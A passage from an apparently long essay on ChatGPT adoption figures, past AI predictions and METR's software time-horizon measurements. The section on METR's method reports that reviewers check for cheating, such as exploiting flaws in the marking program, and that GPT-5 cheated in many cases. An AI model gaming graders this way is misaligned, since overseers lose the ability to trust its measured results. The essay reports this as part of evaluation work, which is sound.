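Growth then slowed. At the end of September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than a year earlier. At the old growth rate it would have had well over two billion. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Chatbot use may not be near its limit, though. Some users went to competitors such as Google's Gemini, and 1.2 billion is only about a fifth of the people online.

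Even so, ChatGPT grew much faster than Facebook. It reached a billion users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook's total was also easier to reach because it counted monthly users rather than weekly ones.

Surveys are a useful check on these figures, because they count people rather than accounts and don't depend on the company's own records. The best series comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which gives the share of US adults who use ChatGPT:

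| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Use among the youngest adults rose by 15 points in one year and by only 3 in the next. Use among the oldest nearly doubled. Total use is still rising steadily because growth among older people is making up for the slowdown among the young. The most recent change is less certain than the earlier ones because Pew changed its question in 2026 to ask about other chatbots as well.

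The American figures also allow a rough comparison with phones. Cellphones took about 17 years from the first sale to reach 39 subscriptions per 100 people, in 2000. Four years after the iPhone came out, 35% of adults had a smartphone. In under three years, 34% had tried ChatGPT. So chatbots spread several times faster than cellphones, but not that much faster than smartphones, and the gap would be smaller if trying a website counted for less than buying a device. On the other hand, people had smartphones such as the BlackBerry before the iPhone, so smartphones took longer than four years to reach 35%.

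Most of the speed-up therefore came before chatbots existed, probably because smartphones didn't need a new network. The first cellphones needed both a new device and a new network, while smartphones needed a new device but could use existing masts. ChatGPT needed neither because it ran in a web browser. It was also free, and people already knew how to type a question. By 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's population were online, according to ITU (2025). OpenAI did need data centres, but they didn't have to be near its users.

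Price also matters, because ChatGPT has a free version and Motorola could not give away a $3,995 phone. The free version now carries advertising, which OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

### What a user count leaves out

People can try a free service and soon drop it, so user totals can be misleading. OpenAI counts anyone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days as a weekly user, so someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. Google reported 540 million monthly users of its social network, Google+, in 2013, but disclosed in 2018 that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. It closed the consumer version the following year.

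Unlike Google+, ChatGPT clearly gets a lot of use. In mid-2025 its 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 25 per person per week, though heavy users could account for many of these. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives a better idea of how much use varies from person to person. In February 2026, 24% of U.S. adults used a chatbot every day, including 4% almost constantly. Another 25% used one several times a week or less, and 51% didn't use one at all.

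Payment is another sign of commitment. About one weekly user in twelve now pays, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The total of 100 million includes business plans, so it is not directly comparable with the February figure, which was about half as large and excluded them.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is decent evidence that people use ChatGPT more over time, although OpenAI left out accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days. The increase in kinds of task is much weaker evidence, because it counts every kind a person has ever tried and so can't fall, even for someone who is losing interest.

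People mostly use the consumer version of ChatGPT for private purposes. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to over 70% in June 2025, according to a PPC Land report on a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. Much of this growth would not show up in statistics about business use or productivity.

Most people who don't use chatbots stay away by choice. In the Pew survey reported by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Only 21% of non-users thought it at least somewhat likely that they would start within a year. If all of them did, and nobody else, use would rise from about half of adults to about 60%. But people aren't very good at predicting their own habits, and some start using AI without deciding to. In the same survey, six in ten adults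 said they read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than use chatbots.

A tougher test of lasting change is whether people give up what they used before. By the end of 2016, about half of American households had a mobile phone and no landline, so going back would have meant installing one. There are early signs that chatbots are replacing older services too. Chegg, a company that sells homework help, cut 45% of its staff in October 2025 and partly blamed AI. One struggling company is much weaker evidence than half the country's households, but mobile phones had been on sale for 33 years by 2016, and ChatGPT had been out for only about three when Chegg made its cuts.

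### Choosing a technology that succeeded

Phones may not be the right comparison because they, like Pong, are a known success. Many other technologies once seemed to be at an early, promising stage, and some of them never led to a breakthrough product like the iPhone.

AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It started a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, and its planners expected a million sets by 1980. The service never got past a few hundred sets. A Picturephone was of little use unless friends and colleagues also had one, so everyone had a reason to wait for others to buy first. Video calls became common about forty years later, on laptops and smartphones that people had bought for other reasons. Anyone who called the Picturephone an early stage of something big was right, but would have lost a lot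 of money by betting that it would take only a few years.

Iridium's satellite phones went on sale in November 1998 and worked almost anywhere on Earth. The system cost about $5 billion and each handset around $3,000, and the company was bankrupt by August 1999. Ordinary mobile networks had reached most of the travelling executives Iridium expected as customers. It survived under new owners, serving ships, soldiers and remote equipment.

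The smart speaker is the product most similar to a chatbot, since people talk to it and it answers. Amazon introduced the Echo in late 2014. More than eleven years later, Gottfried and colleagues found that about a third of American adults had a smart speaker. Smart speakers didn't become the main way people use computers.

Experts have also underestimated new technologies, so a list of only flops would be as misleading as a list of only successes like mobile phones. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American cellphone users by 2000, but by then there were over 100 million subscriptions.

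A fair comparison group would include every technology that looked similar at the time, whatever happened to it later. For Altman's remark, one could take all consumer communication and information products since 1960 that worked in public demonstrations, attracted heavy investment and had leaders who promised mass use, and find how many became as important as the phone and how long those took. If twenty products qualified and five succeeded, the chance of success would be 25%, though it would seem like 100% to someone who looked only at phones.

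The group of products we compare chatbots with has to change as evidence comes in. In December 2026 it makes little sense to include the Picturephone, because a product with a few hundred users is poor evidence about one with over a billion. Products that reach a billion weekly users, such as YouTube and WhatsApp, rarely disappear within a few years. Past product failures are therefore now weak evidence that people will stop using chatbots.

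There is good reason not to assume that chatbots will become as important as mobile phones, and even phones don't support the expectation that AI will mature within a few years. Phones are one of the most successful technologies, yet the iPhone came 24 years after the first mobile phone was sold. Chatbots spread faster because the network they needed already existed. That is no reason to expect them to improve faster, since being able to reach a billion people doesn't make their answers more reliable.

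## Predictions made for 2023 and 2024, and what happened

Altman gave AI ten years to become remarkable. Many other people gave it one or two, and most of their deadlines have now passed.

Some predictions don't fit "true" or "false", because the event happened after the deadline or the prediction was too vague to judge. It is fair to call a prediction late only if the event has since happened, because a forecaster can always insist that an event is still coming.

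### Gwern's forecast for 2022 to 2024

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022) made one of the most detailed forecasts, looking two years ahead from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The scaling hypothesis is that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers make them bigger and train them with more data and computing power. Gwern later added his verdicts in square brackets and linked to an outsider's evaluation dated 4 October 2024.

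He predicted that video generation would be solved next. Earlier systems had convinced him that generating video was expensive rather than hard in principle, and diffusion models had just become the dominant method for generating images. He wrote that the remaining work was engineering, which could take a long time, and that whoever succeeded would probably keep the model private. That is roughly what happened in February 2024, three months before his two years were up, when OpenAI showed clips from Sora but did not let the public use it. But "morally, video is solved" was too strong, because characters' faces still often change between shots.

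By his own account, his worst prediction was that the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their best models. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while startups built the striking applications. Within four months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine and Google had opened its own, Bard, to the public.

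Gwern compares ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and argues that nobody can predict such moments. Even OpenAI didn't expect a somewhat better model with a convenient web page to become so popular. He therefore has a good excuse for not knowing when it would happen, but a weaker one for thinking that the big companies would stay cautious. He expected startups to release striking products, and one hit was enough to change the big companies' minds.

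He also predicted no major progress in driverless cars, even if AI did well elsewhere. His reasons were that cars could not run the largest models, driving demands extreme reliability, and the companies avoided risk. By May 2024 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in parts of three American cities, while its rival Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road after an accident. Whether he was right depends on whether this counts as major progress.

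Gwern expected at least one development that nobody had predicted, and suggested it might come in mathematics. Language models were getting better at code and at reasoning in steps, so he thought automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly. In July 2024, two months after his forecast ended, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The following month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Gwern deserves some credit, but he wrote "perhaps" and gave no probability.

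He also made several technical forecasts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and a "dense" model uses all of them for every word it processes.

| Forecast in May 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spending $10 million to train one model becomes ordinary | True: GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Altman |
| Someone builds a good music generator | True: Suno and Udio did, and record companies sued them |
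| Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, remains the largest dense model | True, as far as public information goes |
| Deep learning takes over the analysis of data in tables | "Largely true", in Gwern's view |
| The largest vision models stop being fooled by subtly altered images | Unproven: researchers lost interest |
| Google DeepMind scales up Gato, one model for games, chat and robots | False: Google moved its efforts to Gemini |
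| China is "probably" overrated | Defensible in May 2024, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now Chinese |

Gwern was not a neutral judge of his own forecasts. He counts his forecast about data in tables as a success, though he acknowledges that experts in the older methods disagree. Even so, it is fairly clear that he was mostly right about what the technology would be able to do, and that his biggest mistake was about what companies would do with it. He also expected progress to be patchy, with people asking why a model that could draw a horse riding an astronaut couldn't do everything else.

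### What people expected of 2023

In November 2022, a user called ryusan8989 asked for predictions for 2023 on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect technology to trigger runaway change. The more modest forecasts got the most votes. The top comment, with 102 votes, was that GPT-4 would be the biggest thing in AI in 2023. One user replied that it would come out in the first quarter, and OpenAI released it on 14 March.

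Two comments tied on 56 votes. One predicted big improvements in turning text into video and 3D models, and the other predicted that image generators would have "hands figured out" by the end of 2023. Both were roughly right, though image generators still sometimes drew hands wrong, and the biggest improvement in video came with Sora, about six weeks into 2024.

The boldest forecasts got much less support. One user, who got five votes, expected GPT-5 by the end of 2023 and AGI, an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do, in 2024. A prediction that a model would solve every Olympiad problem in 2023 got two votes. The main exception was an apparent joke that AGI would come out on New Year's Day, which got 25. Anyone who trusted the most popular answers would have done well, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because early comments tend to collect more votes.

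One sceptic in the thread, a user called Kahing, predicted "gradual tiny steps" and thought the end of 2023 would look much like the end of 2022. Another user, AsuhoChinami, objected that AI art and video had changed enormously since January. Kahing replied that the forecast was mainly about the average citizen's daily life. Both were largely right, AsuhoChinami about capability and Kahing about social effects. Most American adults hadn't tried ChatGPT by the end of 2023.

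A third user, ihateshadylandlords, also expected little to change for the average person in 2023, but on the grounds that new developments would stay in the lab. That assumption proved wrong before the end of the month, when OpenAI made ChatGPT available for free on the web. Gwern had made much the same mistake.

On 31 December 2022 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that 2023 would make 2022 look like a sleepy year for AI. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) reported in *Think AI was impressive last year?* that experts foresaw another year of breakthroughs. According to a summary by Civil Media, a Macedonian news site, she also wrote that image generators had put art and design at risk of mass automation. "At risk" has no date or number, so nobody can say whether that came true.

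Brockman's prediction came true. *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* (Willison, 2023) called 2023 the breakthrough year for large language models, and The Ringer (2023) described AI as spreading "with surreal speed". But Brockman set no measure of success, and he had inside knowledge, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. People outside the company could make similar forecasts. In the *2023 predictions thread* on the forum Tildes, a user called Adys was 90% sure that AI would accelerate and that many more people would start talking about AGI.

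### Taylor's list

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor sets an email reminder for the day a prediction falls due, so she can point out how accurate it was. Her first collection was *2023 in AI predictions*, and she judged claims about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*. Seven of the twelve predictions below come from her lists. Two of them concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend.

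| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, December 2022 | 2023 will make 2022 look sleepy | End of 2023 | True |
| Just_Discussion6287, November 2022 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | End of 2023 | Late: August 2025 |
| EntireContext, November 2022 | A model solves every Olympiad problem | End of 2023 | Late, and nearly met: five of six problems in July 2025 |
| "the gears to ascension", March 2023 | The hard problem of alignment will "hit us like a train" | March 2024 | False: the author conceded |
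| John Pressman, October 2023 | 80% likely that most parties see alignment as largely solved or on track | October 2024 | False: he conceded |
| David Shapiro, 2023 | AGI within about eighteen months | Late 2024 | False |
| Jessica Taylor, around New Year 2024 | The best model will solve fewer than four of eight puzzles | End of 2024 | False: one solved seven |
| Gary Marcus, 2024 | "No massive advance" | End of 2024 | Disputed |
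| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% likely that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Late, if other AI models count: Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Elon Musk, November 2023 | AI can write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, or discover new physics, or invent new technology | November 2026 | Too vague |
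| Siqi Chen, November 2023 | "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant" | November 2026 | False |

Pressman and McLau gave probabilities, so their misses are less serious than if they had predicted with certainty. A forecaster who gives each of ten predictions a 60% chance expects about four of them to be wrong.

### Dates for AGI

phylliidadev (2023), in *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, looked back at a forecast made on Facebook in 2020 that AGI was one to three years away. The reasoning drew on a remark of Gwern's, that testing can prove an ability present but never absent. People kept saying that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and others kept finding a prompt that made it work. It was tempting to conclude that the remaining abilities were hidden in there too. But Gwern's point only means that a failed test is inconclusive. It gives no reason to think that the next ability will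 turn up.

David Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about AI, predicted AI as good as people by 2024. That didn't happen, and in 2025 he made a stronger claim, writing that artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, was "confirmed" for 2026 or 2027.

Musk's forecasts also changed. In late 2023 he predicted that AI would match a great novelist or discover new physics in less than three years. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he expected it to be smarter than any human at anything that year, or in 2026 "for sure".

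Whether the first of these came true depends on how one reads the word "or". If one example is enough, someone could argue that AI had invented new technology by November 2026. If AI must do everything on Musk's list, the prediction has not come true, because AI has yet to write the novel. The list doesn't include mathematics, where AI has done best.

The physicist Max Tegmark pointed out in November 2023 that forecasters on the website Metaculus had cut their estimate of the time until "weak AGI" from 20 years to three in 18 months. The estimate did not guarantee that AGI would arrive within three years, and Taylor warns that people who pass on a forecast may not agree with it. Such a rapid change was a reason both to take short timelines seriously and to doubt that the forecasters knew much.

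Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI has not arrived yet. If he is right, predictions that it would arrive in 2023, 2024 or 2025 were wrong. In 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years. By late November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

A precise definition of AGI makes a forecast easier to check, but it can leave out most of what people mean by the term. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, as well as he could. Taylor marked this false. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reported that by October 2026 about 45% of OpenAI's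 new mathematics papers came with proof code that a computer could check. An AI system, though not his company's, had probably passed Taelin's test by then, but Legg was still waiting for AGI.

### How the sceptics did

Taylor's predictions were among the more sceptical, and she lost the clearest contest on her list. Around New Year 2024 she argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about logic puzzles that people find easy. One puzzle was to fill a four-by-four grid with letters so that one row and one column each contained the same letter four times, a second column contained the same letter three times, and every other row and column contained only different letters. GPT-4 got it wrong.

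Christiano thought there was a 70% chance that an AI system would solve that puzzle by the end of 2024. Taylor prepared eight puzzles of similar difficulty, kept seven of them offline, and predicted that the best model would solve fewer than four. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, solved seven. She had said in advance that losing might mean short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought. She also underestimated progress when she predicted that models would still struggle with easy puzzles about repeated words in July 2025.

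Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, made seven predictions for the end of 2024 and later judged them all correct. Several were right, including that AI companies would cut their prices and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. But he expected seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, and there were more.

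Marcus's most disputed prediction for 2024 was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, so he was right by the test he named. But it did release o1 and announce o3, a stronger reasoning model, which many people considered a massive advance. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, an optimistic forecast, predicted "GPT-5 or equivalent" in 2024, with a jump as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If o3 counts as an equivalent, that forecast was right and Marcus was wrong about the advance. If it doesn't, Marcus was right and the forecast was about eight months early.

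Marcus did better with his forecast for 2025. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had agreed on ten hard tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books and following the plot of a new film. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct, since AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but could not pass four of the ten.

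Forecasts of a slowdown did badly. In 2023 Brian Chau wrote that AI progress was slowing down or close to it, and that economists should assume capabilities would stay near their current level. That forecast has already failed. He also gave AGI less than a 5% chance by 2043, which nobody can confirm until then.

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, published dated predictions running to 2050, which he reviews every New Year's Day. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) was his fifth review. In a later one, he noted that people had "hotly announced and disputed" the end of scaling, meaning the end of large gains from making models bigger. Those who announced it may have been right about that method, but reasoning models gave developers another way to improve their systems, as in Ge and colleagues' model of two S-curves.

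### Whose predictions end up on a list

A commenter objected that Taylor's 2023 list was mostly about short deadlines. The commenter pointed out that many people thought AGI was far away, and that some gave it less than a 1% chance by 2027. Their forecasts were just as testable, the commenter argued, because they would be badly wrong if AGI arrived that year. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed like the default view to her, and that the people around her who made specific, testable claims mostly expected AGI soon. She added several sceptics to the list, including Chau. In her review of 2025, she acknowledged that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

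Counting hits and misses among public predictions can give a misleading picture of how accurate people were. If five people in a hundred publicly predict that AGI will arrive by 2024, and the other 95 think the idea is absurd but say nothing, a list of public predictions will contain five entries, all wrong, even though 95% of the people were right.

Some sceptics may also keep quiet because they fear embarrassment later. In late 2023, Brooks coined the acronym FOBAWTPALSL for this, short for "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later".

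Sceptics may also have made mistakes that nobody wrote down. For example, some of the 95 may have thought that an AI gold medal at the Olympiad was decades away.

Deadlines add a second bias. Any early count will contain many enthusiasts' failures and few sceptics' successes, because a forecast of AGI by 2024 can fail in 2024 but a forecast of no AGI before 2043 can't come true until 2043. An early count can also miss forecasts that were too cautious. In 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected language models to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems by 2030. He proposed testing this with randomly chosen theorems and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. Nobody seems to have run the test, but the results of autumn 2026 suggest that his forecast came true about four years early.

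These biases make it hard to use such a list to compare enthusiasts with sceptics. They are less of a problem for comparing different kinds of claims by enthusiasts, because those claims come from similar people and have similar deadlines.

### How often "wrong" meant "late"

Nine of the twelve predictions in the table failed by their deadline. Three narrow ones, about a product release, a mathematics contest and a prize problem, have since come true or nearly so. A fourth, Taylor's puzzle forecast, failed because she expected too little. The other five concerned AGI, AI smarter than any human, godlike AI or the fate of the alignment problem, and none has come true so far.

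Taylor's verdicts for 2025 follow a similar pattern, though twelve hand-picked predictions can't give a reliable percentage. Of the twelve, she found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. One false prediction was that a model would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The best score she found was 37.2%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for a model using tools, so the forecast was about a year early. Another false prediction was that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. It had come nowhere near doing so by the deadline, and it still hasn't.

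A prediction that comes true late can still be far off, and a company that planned around the original date could be in serious trouble. GPT-5 and the Olympiad result both took about two and a half times as long as forecast. The Olympiad result came 19 months after its deadline. If the relevant ability doubled every seven months, as METR's time horizon has done, AI had reached only about 15% of the necessary level by the deadline.

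Narrow predictions about the near future did much better. In March 2023 one forecaster made seven predictions about what AI products would do by the end of that year. *Rating my AI Predictions* found that only one was on the wrong side of 50%, because a model accepted audio sooner than the forecaster had expected.

Accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a story describing each year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judged seven of his nine claims about 2022 totally correct, but only five of ten about 2023 and seven of sixteen about 2024. That is still impressive for someone writing before ChatGPT. In *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander wrote that predicting five years ahead felt fifty times harder than predicting one.

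Social upheaval is harder to forecast than technical progress because it also depends on people putting the technology to use. For 2025, Altman predicted fully autonomous AI workers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Even when a model can do part of a job, employers need to trust it, reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

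One social forecast from the r/singularity thread has held up well. A user called Danger-Dom predicted that AI companionship, which people can take up without an employer's approval, would grow surprisingly fast once people could talk to AI as they do on a video call. Four years later, a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026).

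## Software work, where measured progress has been fastest

Ricón offered four bets in 2022 and has given up only one, which was about software. Because a computer can check code, developers can reward a model during training each time its program works, a method called reinforcement learning. They can also measure its progress without relying on anyone's opinion.

The best-known measurement is METR's chart of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart shows real and very fast progress, but the tasks it is based on are much tidier than the work in most jobs.

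### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because 1 × 2 × 4 = 2 × 2 × 2.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks, six times each, and a program marks the results.
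3. For each model, METR fits a curve to success against task length. It starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

The curve in the third step is the logistic curve again, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, not how something grows over time. One way to write it is:

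chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and about a tenth if b is 0.6. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly five hours at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

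The people doing the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that they earned extra for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. Reviewers also check the models' runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the marking program. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of GPT-5 cheating.

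The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. An AI agent usually finishes several times faster than the human. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours at the time, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

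### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, gives new estimates for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information.

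| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
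| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 72,000-fold since GPT-2. That is 16 doublings, or one every five or six months on average.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the familiar seven-month doubling time, but recent doublings have been faster. The January 2026 revision kept the seven-month figure for the whole period but gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by METR's November 2026 update.

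Small differences in doubling time have a big effect. Suppose the best model has a horizon of five hours on 1 January:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 6 months | 2 | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 50 hours | About 500 hours |

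After two years, the fastest rate gives a horizon of about three working months and the slowest gives just over one working week. The best measured horizon rose from about five hours at the start of 2026 to about 40 hours by November, close to the four-month row.

### How much of the speed-up is real

Part of the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. For the revision, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. On the new set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones.

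The time-horizon scale may also have made progress look faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a modest improvement could double a model's time horizon almost four times. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by early 2025.

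That can't explain what happened in 2026, though, because the growth from five hours to forty was all above the easy stretch. Faster progress also had a plausible technical cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the METR trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared and companies began using much more reinforcement learning. A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

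The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Companies can easily multiply a small budget by ten, but not one that already takes up much of what they have. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and including them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is twice as long as it should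 be, every horizon doubles too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the horizon has been growing even faster than METR estimates.

### When the hard tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these. The other times were estimates.

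Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. The estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time therefore depends heavily on a handful of tasks, and it rises a lot if a few of them happen to be unusually easy for AI. The interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one model is as large as 13 months of progress.

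In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks. The new report is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026).

Just before the measurements became so uncertain, Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR by then, forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. It was about five hours on 14 January, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

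Seven weeks later, she abandoned her January forecast. The horizon in February was 12 hours, half her median, but ten months remained. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow to about 32 hours by December. Her new guess was over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at the upper edge of her January range, so that forecast seems to have been too low. Her March guess may prove too high, since Astra is well below it with a few weeks of the year left.

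She also doubted whether very long horizons mean much. A team can split a month-long project into parts and may finish sooner, but it can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. METR uses the same idea to exclude tasks that only seem long, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Cotra argued that if most big projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI system that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on a project of any size. Some copies could act as managers, assigning tasks and keeping records. Companies had already used agents to write a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), either of which would take a person weeks or months. But both projects have exceptionally clear goals. Cotra suspected that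 the approach would not fully work elsewhere, because dividing a six-month project so neatly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

### Experienced developers on their own code

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves time for experienced developers, which benchmarks can't show. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

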